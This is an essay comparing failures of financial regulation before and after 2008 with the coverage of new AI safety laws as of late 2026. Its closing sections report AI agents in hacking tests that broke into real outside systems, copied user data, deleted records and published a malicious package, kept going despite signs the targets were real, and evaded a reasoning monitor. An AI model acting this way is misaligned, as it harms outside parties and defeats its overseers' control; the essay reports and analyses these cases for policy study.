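Spain's full capital charge on guarantees kept its banks out of the conduit business, so they avoided the runs of August 2007. But its savings banks, which the Bank of Spain supervised, lost heavily on ordinary loans to property developers and home buyers. In 2012 the government took over Bankia, a merger of seven savings banks, and borrowed about €41 billion from the eurozone's rescue fund to repair the banking system. The capital rule had kept banks from taking risks through conduits, but it did not stop a property boom funded partly by foreign capital. Spain's later crisis also had other causes, including the recession and the eurozone's debt troubles, so it is weaker evidence about 2008 than about the limits of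 a good rule.

*Unfinished Business* (Bayoumi, 2017) argues that the crisis had different origins in northern Europe and the United States. In northern Europe, regulators let large banks use their own risk models to calculate capital. By 2008, a bank with €60 of loans for each euro of capital could count as better capitalised than one with €12. In the United States, business moved from commercial banks to investment banks that held less capital. If this is right, weak rules explain more of the European crisis, and the regulatory perimeter explains more of the American one. Citigroup and WaMu do not fit the American part of the argument well, but the book helps to explain why European banks had about half of all bank write-downs.

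### The failures compared

The table classifies the main failures. "Ordinary bank supervision" in the last column means the capital rules and examinations that a typical large bank faced at the time. It does not include deposit insurance or central bank loans.

| Failure | Outside the rules | Weak rule | Supervisor did not act | Would ordinary bank supervision have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
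| Conduits guaranteed by banks | The conduit, but not the guarantee | Yes | Mostly followed the weak rule | No |
| Conduits sponsored by mortgage lenders | Yes | No bank rule applied | No bank supervisor | Possibly |
| Reserve Primary Fund | Only bank rules | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| AIG | The swaps, but not the group | No rule on the swaps | Yes | Probably not |
| Bear Stearns | Only bank rules | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
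| Lehman Brothers | Only bank rules | Yes | Partly | Possibly |
| Citigroup | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UBS | No | Yes | Partly, for lack of information | No |
| Northern Rock | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| RBS | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Washington Mutual | No | Partly | Yes | No |

The Reserve Primary Fund is the clearest case in which bank rules would have helped. It held about $31 billion in commercial paper. An 8% capital requirement at full risk weight would have required it to hold about $2.5 billion of capital against that paper, three times what it had invested in Lehman's debt.

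The same calculation produces a very different result for AIG. At the 20% weight for top-rated slices, the capital requirement on its $78 billion of swaps on mixed CDOs would have been about $1.2 billion, while losses exceeded $30 billion. A bank examiner might have studied the contracts more closely than the Office of Thrift Supervision did, but Citibank's examiners knew about its liquidity puts and still considered the risk low.

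The main change for Bear Stearns would have been a leverage requirement, but the minimum for American banking groups with large trading businesses was capital equal to only 3% of assets, about what Bear Stearns had. The entry for Lehman is more generous because a bank supervisor could have acted on the weakness that officials saw by June 2008, though it was late by then to raise capital.

Demyanyk and Loutskina's work suggests that applying bank rules to the mortgage lenders might have helped, but WaMu's record under close examination is a reason for caution. Normal FSA supervision might have helped Northern Rock, but RBS received roughly normal supervision, and the FSA missed the funding risk at RBS too.

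Weak rules appear in more rows of the table than either gaps in regulation or failures of supervision. Only the mortgage lenders' conduits were wholly outside regulation. At most of the other firms, a supervisor had some authority but the rules demanded too little.

A table of failures is biased, however, because it leaves out the firms that survived. None of the five big American investment banks got through 2008 as an independent investment bank, while many large commercial banks were strong enough to help with the rescues. Greenlaw and colleagues put investment banks' assets at around 20 to 25 times their equity and commercial banks' at 10 to 12 times, so commercial banks could lose about twice as large a share of their assets before their equity was gone. Bank regulation may therefore have prevented failures that the table doesn't show. But commercial banks also held more ordinary loans,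 which carried full risk weights, so investment banks under the same rules might still have had much higher leverage.

### What if the bank rules had covered everyone?

If governments had extended the bank rules of 2007 to conduits, investment banks and AIG's swaps, they would have brought them under the regime that was already failing at Citigroup and UBS. The newly regulated firms would have needed more capital for ordinary loans, but very little for the top-rated mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. Their examiners would have trusted the same credit ratings. Extending the rules would probably have reduced leverage somewhat and given officials better information, without stopping the build-up of super-senior slices.

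The best reply is that banks get deposit insurance and central bank loans as well as rules and examiners, and this support can stop a run even when supervision is poor. Government guarantees quickly calmed the runs on money market funds and Northern Rock, although nobody had improved their supervision. Despite its supervisors' mistakes, Citigroup survived with public support and never had to sell all its assets at once, as a bankrupt firm might.

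This is a serious objection, but being ordinary banks would have protected these firms less than the emergency guarantees did. Deposit insurance covers accounts only up to a limit, and the lenders who left conduits and investment banks were institutions with millions at stake. WaMu suffered a run despite deposit insurance, and news of a central bank loan started the run on Northern Rock. Lehman failed even though it had been able to borrow from the Federal Reserve since March 2008. Governments would have had to guarantee most short-term lending to these firms to be sure of stopping the runs of 2007 and 2008.

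A guarantee of that size also encourages risk. Suppose a firm without a guarantee has a serious loss in 5% of years, and half of these losses cause a run, so runs happen in 2.5% of years. With a guarantee and a weak supervisor, the firm takes more risk and has a serious loss in 8% of years, but only a tenth of these losses cause a run. Runs then happen in 0.8% of years, but the public pays for many of the losses.

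Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, found that deposit insurance made banks riskier in good times and steadier in the crisis. Over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit, though good supervision reduced the harm. *Systemic risk, bank capital, and deposit insurance around the world* (Bostandzic, Pelster and Weiß, 2014) gives some support to the stabilizing effect, finding that banks were more vulnerable in a crisis where insurance left more of the risk with banks and depositors. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks in countries with deposit insurance had more bank-specific risk before the crisis but performed no worse during it.

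Bringing shadow banks into the regulated system could therefore have made some runs less likely, even under the supervisors of 2007. But much of that benefit would have come from public money, and governments would have had to risk more of it the weaker the supervision was.

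## What happened when financial rules were extended after 2008

After the crisis, governments made bank rules much stricter and extended some of them to other firms. The years since are a partial test of both explanations. Later trouble came from outside the banks as well as from closely supervised banks.

### How strict rules push business outside

The economist Charles Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, explained why extending the perimeter never fully solves the problem. His argument has four steps:

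1. An effective rule stops firms from doing something profitable, so returns inside the perimeter fall.
2. Business moves just outside, where returns are better. Regulated firms follow it by setting up related companies there, as banks did with conduits.
3. In a panic, lenders pull their money out of the less protected firms and rush it back to the protected ones.
4. The firms outside have to sell assets quickly, which makes the panic worse.

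This depends on how strict the rules are, as an invented example shows. Suppose capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than safe borrowing, as in the earlier calculation for conduits. An unregulated lender chooses to hold capital equal to 6% of its loans, which costs it an extra 0.3% of the loans a year. Moving a loan outside costs a bank 0.2% of the loan a year in legal and other expenses.

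| Capital requirement for banks | Extra yearly cost of capital inside | Saving from moving outside | Saving after expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | −0.1% |
| 12% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 16% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The loan stays in the bank when the capital requirement is 8% and leaves when it is 12%, even though the rules cover the same firms in both cases. Which firms the rules cover therefore matters more as the rules get stricter. Extending the weak bank rules of 2007 to more firms would have done little, but extending the stricter rules that replaced them would do more.

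Goodhart returned to the problem in an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report he wrote with four other economists. He conceded that the report's proposal to raise capital requirements during booms would have the same weakness. He also rejected two alternatives, regulating every financial firm alike, which he considered incompatible with a market economy, and regulating none, which he considered politically unacceptable.

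The appendix also gives an example that predates conduits. In the early 1970s, "fringe banks" outside the Bank of England's controls financed much of Britain's property boom. When they collapsed in 1973, the Bank organised a rescue of the better ones, and a 1979 law extended regulation to all banks.

Business that moves outside regulation does not always do harm, because the aim of regulation is to protect the firms whose failure would disrupt the whole system. British regulators were relieved that foreign banks had financed Canary Wharf, a large London office development. Goodhart suggested drawing the boundary of regulation where money does not easily cross it. Hedge funds, for example, could stay unregulated if they were small enough to fail without disrupting the system and their investors could not withdraw quickly. Large firms could either shrink or accept regulation.

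### What governments changed

International rules agreed in 2010 raised the basic requirement for a bank's strongest form of capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, with more for the largest banks. Large banks also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, compared with one week in Northern Rock's test. Regulators added regular stress tests and made banks plan for their own failure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* credits these reforms with making it less likely that one bank's failure would bring down the system, but argues that they left a boundary problem behind.

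Governments also extended regulation outwards in three main ways. In the United States, a new council of regulators could put any systemically important firm under Federal Reserve supervision. It chose AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. MetLife won its release in court. GE Capital sold most of its business, as Goodhart had suggested such firms might, and the council released it. By October 2018 the council had also released AIG and Prudential, which left no firms on its list.

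The second change made firms trade many standard derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. For derivatives outside clearing houses, regulators introduced collateral rules like those that could have limited AIG's swaps. A secretary general of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, described the aim as turning "unmanageable counterparty credit risk into potentially manageable liquidity risk". That means firms have less reason to fear that the other side will default, but they may need a lot of cash quickly when prices move.

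The SEC also changed its rules for money market funds. From 2016, funds that took institutions' money and lent it to private borrowers had to let their share price move with the value of their assets. If a fund's easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, it could charge a fee on withdrawals or suspend them. About $1 trillion moved to funds that held government debt and did not face these restrictions.

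### Trouble outside the banks, 2020 to 2022

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, institutions withdrew about 30% of their money from the publicly offered funds of this kind in two weeks. The SEC's 30% threshold probably made the run worse, because investors could see a fund approaching it and had good reason to withdraw before the fund could stop them. The Federal Reserve again offered banks loans to buy the funds' assets, as it had in 2008. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between the threshold and suspending withdrawals.

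The market for US Treasury bonds, normally the easiest market in the world to sell in, also came under strain. Hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money sold them, as did bond funds and foreign governments. Dealers owned by banks had limited room to buy, probably in part because the leverage requirement treats a Treasury bond like any other asset. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month and temporarily left them out of the leverage calculation. A stricter rule for banks may therefore have made a panic among other firms harder to absorb.

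Archegos, which collapsed in March 2021, was much further outside the rules. It invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, and as a family office it did not have to register with the SEC as an investment adviser. Archegos used swaps under which banks bought shares, passed on any gains and charged it for any losses. Each bank saw its own trades but not the full size of Archegos's bets. When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

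Officials would have known more about Archegos if it had been registered, but its lenders were already regulated. Credit Suisse had accepted collateral worth only about 7.5% of the value of many of its swaps with Archegos. Goldman Sachs also lent to Archegos but avoided serious losses by selling early. A supervisor could have questioned the collateral terms without having authority over Archegos.

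British pension funds ran into trouble in September 2022. Many used specialist funds that borrowed to buy long-term government bonds, so that the pension funds' assets would rise and fall in value with their future pension payments. A specialist fund might, for example, hold £100 of bonds, bought with £70 of borrowed money and £30 of its own.

| | Before | After bonds fall by 20% | After selling to restore the original leverage |
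|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | £100 | £80 | £33 |
| Borrowing | £70 | £70 | £23 |
| The fund's own money | £30 | £10 | £10 |

Without new money from the pension schemes, the fund must sell more than half its remaining bonds. When the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, yields on 30-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days, and many funds tried to sell at once. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop these sales from pushing prices down and forcing more sales.

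The pension schemes were short of cash for collateral but not necessarily insolvent, since higher yields also reduced the estimated cost of future pensions. Their regulators had not made the funds hold enough cash, so the failure was closer to a weak rule than to an absence of regulation. The shortage was also the kind of liquidity risk that collateral rules can create.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

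Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology companies in California and lent to them. It grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low.

A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $76 per $100 of face value if new bonds pay 4.5%. Banks of SVB's size could leave such losses out of their regulatory capital until they sold the bonds. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

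Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) reviewed its failure in under seven weeks and warned that they were writing with hindsight (Federal Reserve, 2023). They blamed SVB's managers and board first, but also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and acted too slowly on the ones they saw. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

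The Federal Reserve published the list with the date of each finding. It shows what examiners were concentrating on.

| Subject | Open findings | When examiners issued them |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 | June 2019 to December 2022 |
| Liquidity | 6 | November 2021 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 | November 2022 |
| Everything else, including the board, auditing and lending | 11 | February 2021 to January 2023 |

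Examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB handled interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made only informal comments until they issued a formal finding less than four months before the bank failed. They planned to lower the related rating but had not done so when SVB failed. According to the Federal Reserve, they rated SVB's liquidity as satisfactory in August 2022, nine months after finding basic faults in it. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. The shortfall broke a federal rule, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of it as an operational problem.

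In 2022 supervisors began drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its management and liquidity controls. They worked on it for more than seven months but never delivered it. The review described a culture in which staff kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus. David Beim had found a similar culture at the New York Fed in 2009.

Rules also mattered at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision at SVB by at least three years. Policymakers also discouraged examiners from applying large-bank standards before a bank reached the threshold. When SVB crossed it in 2021, the supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20 and had to start almost afresh. A size threshold like this creates a second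 boundary among firms that are already regulated, and SVB grew past it faster than its supervisors could adjust.

The Federal Reserve thought that the earlier, tougher requirements would have made SVB more resilient but might not have saved it. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, which criticized the review, put more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. These explain why SVB lost money in 2022, but not why it had been breaking its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017.

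### Credit Suisse's supervisor saw the trouble

Credit Suisse failed nine days after SVB, though its supervisor had been far more active than SVB's. FINMA, the agency that replaced the Swiss Federal Banking Commission in 2009, carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), these produced 382 demands for action, 113 of them on high or critical risks. From 2012, FINMA also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. It raised the bank's capital requirement, restricted some of its business, and from the summer of 2022 told it to prepare to sell parts of itself.

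Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements, but it had lost clients' trust through repeated scandals, unfinished changes of strategy and large losses, including on Archegos. Clients withdrew money faster than the liquidity rules allowed for. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse, with support from central bank loans and a government guarantee.

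FINMA (2023) said it had exhausted its legal powers. It could not fine the bank, and Swiss law, unlike British law, did not let it hold named managers responsible for particular failings. These are gaps in its authority over a bank it already supervised. But FINMA also promised to impose extra capital charges more systematically, which suggests it could have made more use of a power it had.

In their summary, *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024), the Swiss parliament's investigators blamed years of mismanagement at the bank, but they also criticised FINMA for relaxing capital requirements and called its supervision ineffective. On capital requirements, FINMA's own report says that a 2013 change in the law obliged it to grant relief to individual companies within the group. The investigators did not find that official misconduct had caused the crisis.

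SVB's supervisors were slow to decide to act, while FINMA acted many times but could not make Credit Suisse fix its problems. Staffing may have contributed, since FINMA used about 40 full-time posts to supervise UBS and Credit Suisse together, fewer than the 50 or so examiners at Citibank alone before 2008.

### A poor experiment

In *What SVB and Credit Suisse tell us about financial regulations*, Danielsson and Goodhart argued that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse should have failed, given everything governments had done since 2008. Episodes outside the banks cast just as much doubt on the view that regulation now covered enough firms.

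| Episode | Position in 2020–23 | Main weakness | Official support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money market funds | Regulated, but not as banks | A rule that rewarded leaving early | Central bank loans |
| Treasury market | Hedge funds outside bank rules, dealers largely inside | Borrowing by investors, and too little capacity among dealers | Central bank purchases |
| Archegos | Largely outside | Banks that asked for too little collateral | None |
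| British pension funds | Regulated, but not as banks | Too little cash for collateral | Central bank purchases |
| SVB | Inside, under lighter rules until 2021 | Slow supervision and weakened rules | Guarantee of all deposits |
| Credit Suisse | Inside | Management that did not fix known problems | Central bank loans and a state guarantee |

Only Archegos was largely unregulated, and it did most of its damage through regulated banks. The record therefore gives little support for extending rules to more firms without considering what those rules require. It does support monitoring non-bank firms, because their forced sales twice disrupted government bond markets within days.

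Beyond that, the evidence is hard to interpret. Central banks or governments intervened in every case except Archegos, so nobody knows how far the damage would otherwise have spread. Firms may also have taken more risk because they expected help. Large banks came through 2020 well, perhaps because they had more capital, or perhaps because governments were paying wages and supporting the banks' borrowers. Most rich countries tightened bank rules and extended regulation beyond banks at about the same time, so there is no good way to separate the two effects by comparing countries.

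### American supervision changes direction

US bank supervisors had become less assertive before SVB failed. From 2018 the Federal Reserve emphasised that its guidance did not have the force of law, and its staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. There is a fair case for this, because a bank should not have to obey informal demands that no law or formal rule authorises, and examiners can be wrong. But the review linked the shift to slower action. In 2021, for example, staff told SVB to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it. The number of supervisory staff also fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while bank assets grew by 37%.

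By contrast, *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), given to Congress, compared the supervision of SVB to management consulting and argued that examiners needed to concentrate on core financial risks rather than be tougher in general. The list of findings partly supports this argument, because 13 findings concerned technology and data and one concerned the interest rate risk that started the run.

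In 2025 the Federal Reserve moved in this direction. It told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork, and planned to cut its supervisory staff in Washington by about 30%. It also changed its rating system so that a large banking group could count as well managed with one of its three ratings below standard. SVB's parent company would have counted as well managed under this rule in August 2022, when examiners rated its governance deficient but its capital and liquidity satisfactory. They had separately downgraded the bank itself.

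Supporters said the changes would stop examiners from burying serious problems under minor ones. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had commissioned the SVB review, opposed weakening supervision. The strongest reason to share his concern is that poor management often shows up before losses do, as it did at WaMu. Focusing on financial risk could have helped at SVB, but only if examiners had also acted sooner, and requiring clearer evidence of harm tends to make them wait. Cutting staff is harder to defend, given the studies that found banks took less risk under closer supervision.

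### Lending outside the banks today

Non-bank financial firms held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the FSB (2025). Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks' assets. These figures include pension funds and insurers, most of which do not resemble the shadow banks of 2007. The FSB's narrower measure, which covers activities with bank-like risks, was $76.3 trillion. The 51% share was close to its pre-pandemic level, so business has not been moving steadily out of banks in recent years.

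Private credit, in which investment funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies, fits Goodhart's prediction better. American private credit vehicles held about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, up from roughly $240 billion in 2012, according to Federal Reserve research reported in EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). Stricter bank rules are one plausible cause of this growth, but years of low interest rates also led investors to seek higher returns.

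Many of these funds make a run less likely by locking up investors' money for years, as Goodhart wanted hedge funds to do. Others allow regular withdrawals. After two American borrowers, Tricolor and First Brands, failed in 2025, investors pulled money out and some funds restricted withdrawals, according to mallowstreet's *FSB warns of 'difficult to detect' risks in private credit*.

Banks also lend to the funds, and officials are unsure how much. The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market* says national authorities reported about $220 billion of loans and unused credit lines, while commercial estimates ran from $270 billion to $500 billion. Even the highest estimate is small compared with banks' total assets. A Boston Fed study found that this lending had grown over the past decade (Volkova (2026), in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private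 credit*). In October 2026 the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to be adding to risks in the financial system for now, but that officials needed more information (Volkova (2026), in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). The FSB has noted that the market has not yet been through a long recession.

Banks also pay private credit funds to take on some of the risk of their loans, which can reduce the capital the banks must hold. This resembles AIG's swaps with European banks, except that the funds usually put up the money in advance. The protection is weaker if the bank lent the fund that money. Suppose a fund covers the first $50 million of losses on a bank's loans, using $15 million of its own and $35 million borrowed from the same bank. If the loans lose $50 million and the fund has nothing else, the bank gets its $50 million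 but loses the $35 million it lent. The bank's supervisor could discover the lending by asking who financed the fund, even without authority over the fund.

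## Which AI developers are covered by safety rules, and where failures have occurred

American bank oversight in 2007 depended on a firm's legal form. Who is covered by the new laws on catastrophic risk from AI depends mainly on how much computation a developer used to train a model, because computation is easy to count and tends to rise with capability. These laws place their main safety duties on frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the most capable level. The table shows the main rules and commitments as of December 2026.

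| Rules | Status | What triggers coverage | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Enforceable since August 2026 | Training above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General |
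| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | A new state office and the Attorney General |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | A company's agreement | Federal officials, on unpublished terms |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | A company's signature | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since 2023 | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration |

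### Europe: wide powers and a small staff

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains two thresholds in the AI Act. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

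Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the higher computation threshold that is just as capable as models above it. A company above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most capable.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that began on that date. The AI Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model, for which it may use independent experts and ask for the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever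 is higher.

In July the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more. The two teams together have 72 people, while the OCC kept about 50 examiners at Citibank alone. The office also enforces rules on chatbots and deepfakes.

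The office plans to start with dialogue rather than its strongest powers. The European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and wrote that in this respect "nothing changes in August". Most of the leading developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. Dialogue can be an efficient way to learn about a new technology, but it can also turn into the kind of deference that David Beim found at the New York Fed. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell which is happening.

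### The American states: mostly disclosure

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Its threshold for training computation is ten times the European one. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The table applies this rule to three invented models and ignores any later training.

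| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU systemic-risk duties | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | No, unless designated | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Presumed | Yes |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers above both its computing and revenue thresholds to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The office reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, but neither has a team of examiners with a right to test models.

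The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the listed events involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The exception, which doesn't require any harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

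New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also creates an office within the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, and that office can write further rules. The arrangement could become closer to supervision, depending on whom the office hires and what rules it writes.

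### Voluntary arrangements in Washington, and China's rules

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework's terms are confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing.

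The arrangement may be less voluntary than its name suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. Officials therefore have some power over covered companies, but outsiders cannot check what the officials examine or what standard they apply.

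On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will be more like accountants or credit-rating agencies than bank supervisors, because the companies they audit will hire them.

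China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply based on how a company uses a model, not how the model was trained. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not cover companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. The news site ifeng reported in November 2026 that the government planned to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life.

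### What lies outside, or may do

Developers below the thresholds have few safety duties under the Western laws, unless the Commission designates one of their models. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

Safety rules also mostly exclude people who modify open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only by using more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Someone can remove a model's trained refusals with a tiny fraction of that amount. California's definition also appears to exclude modifiers, because it covers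 only those who themselves use, or intend to use, enough computation to reach its threshold.

Releasing a model's weights does not exempt its original developer from the EU's systemic-risk duties. But once people have downloaded the model, neither the developer nor a regulator can easily withdraw it. How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Open-weight models are further behind the strongest models inside the leading companies, because those companies have not released everything they have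 built.

California's law expressly covers models that a company uses only internally. The EU Act does not mention them, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, called their position an open question. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build the next model might meet neither condition. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the Act should still cover internal models unless the company developed and used them solely for scientific research. If the Commission disagreed, a company could keep its most capable model outside the rules by not selling it.

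### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent ran on two OpenAI models. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

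Anthropic has published the most detailed account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four incidents.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
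| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |

All four happened in hacking exercises that one outside partner had built. The immediate cause was a mistake about internet access. The instructions said the model had none, but the partner's test environment was connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

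On 30 July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, and no goal beyond the exercise.

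The internal model may also have stopped by chance. When researchers reran that incident, the model kept attacking in most runs.

Anthropic has since tightened its test environments, set conditions for outside partners and added monitoring. Newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of one exercise, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. One of the new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's role is close to a bank examiner's, but its access comes from a contract and it has no power to order changes.

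An incident also occurred during government testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Does the EU's law reach the tests?

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, though a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes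 loom*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests of the kind it runs before release, so on a plain reading the Act does not cover them.

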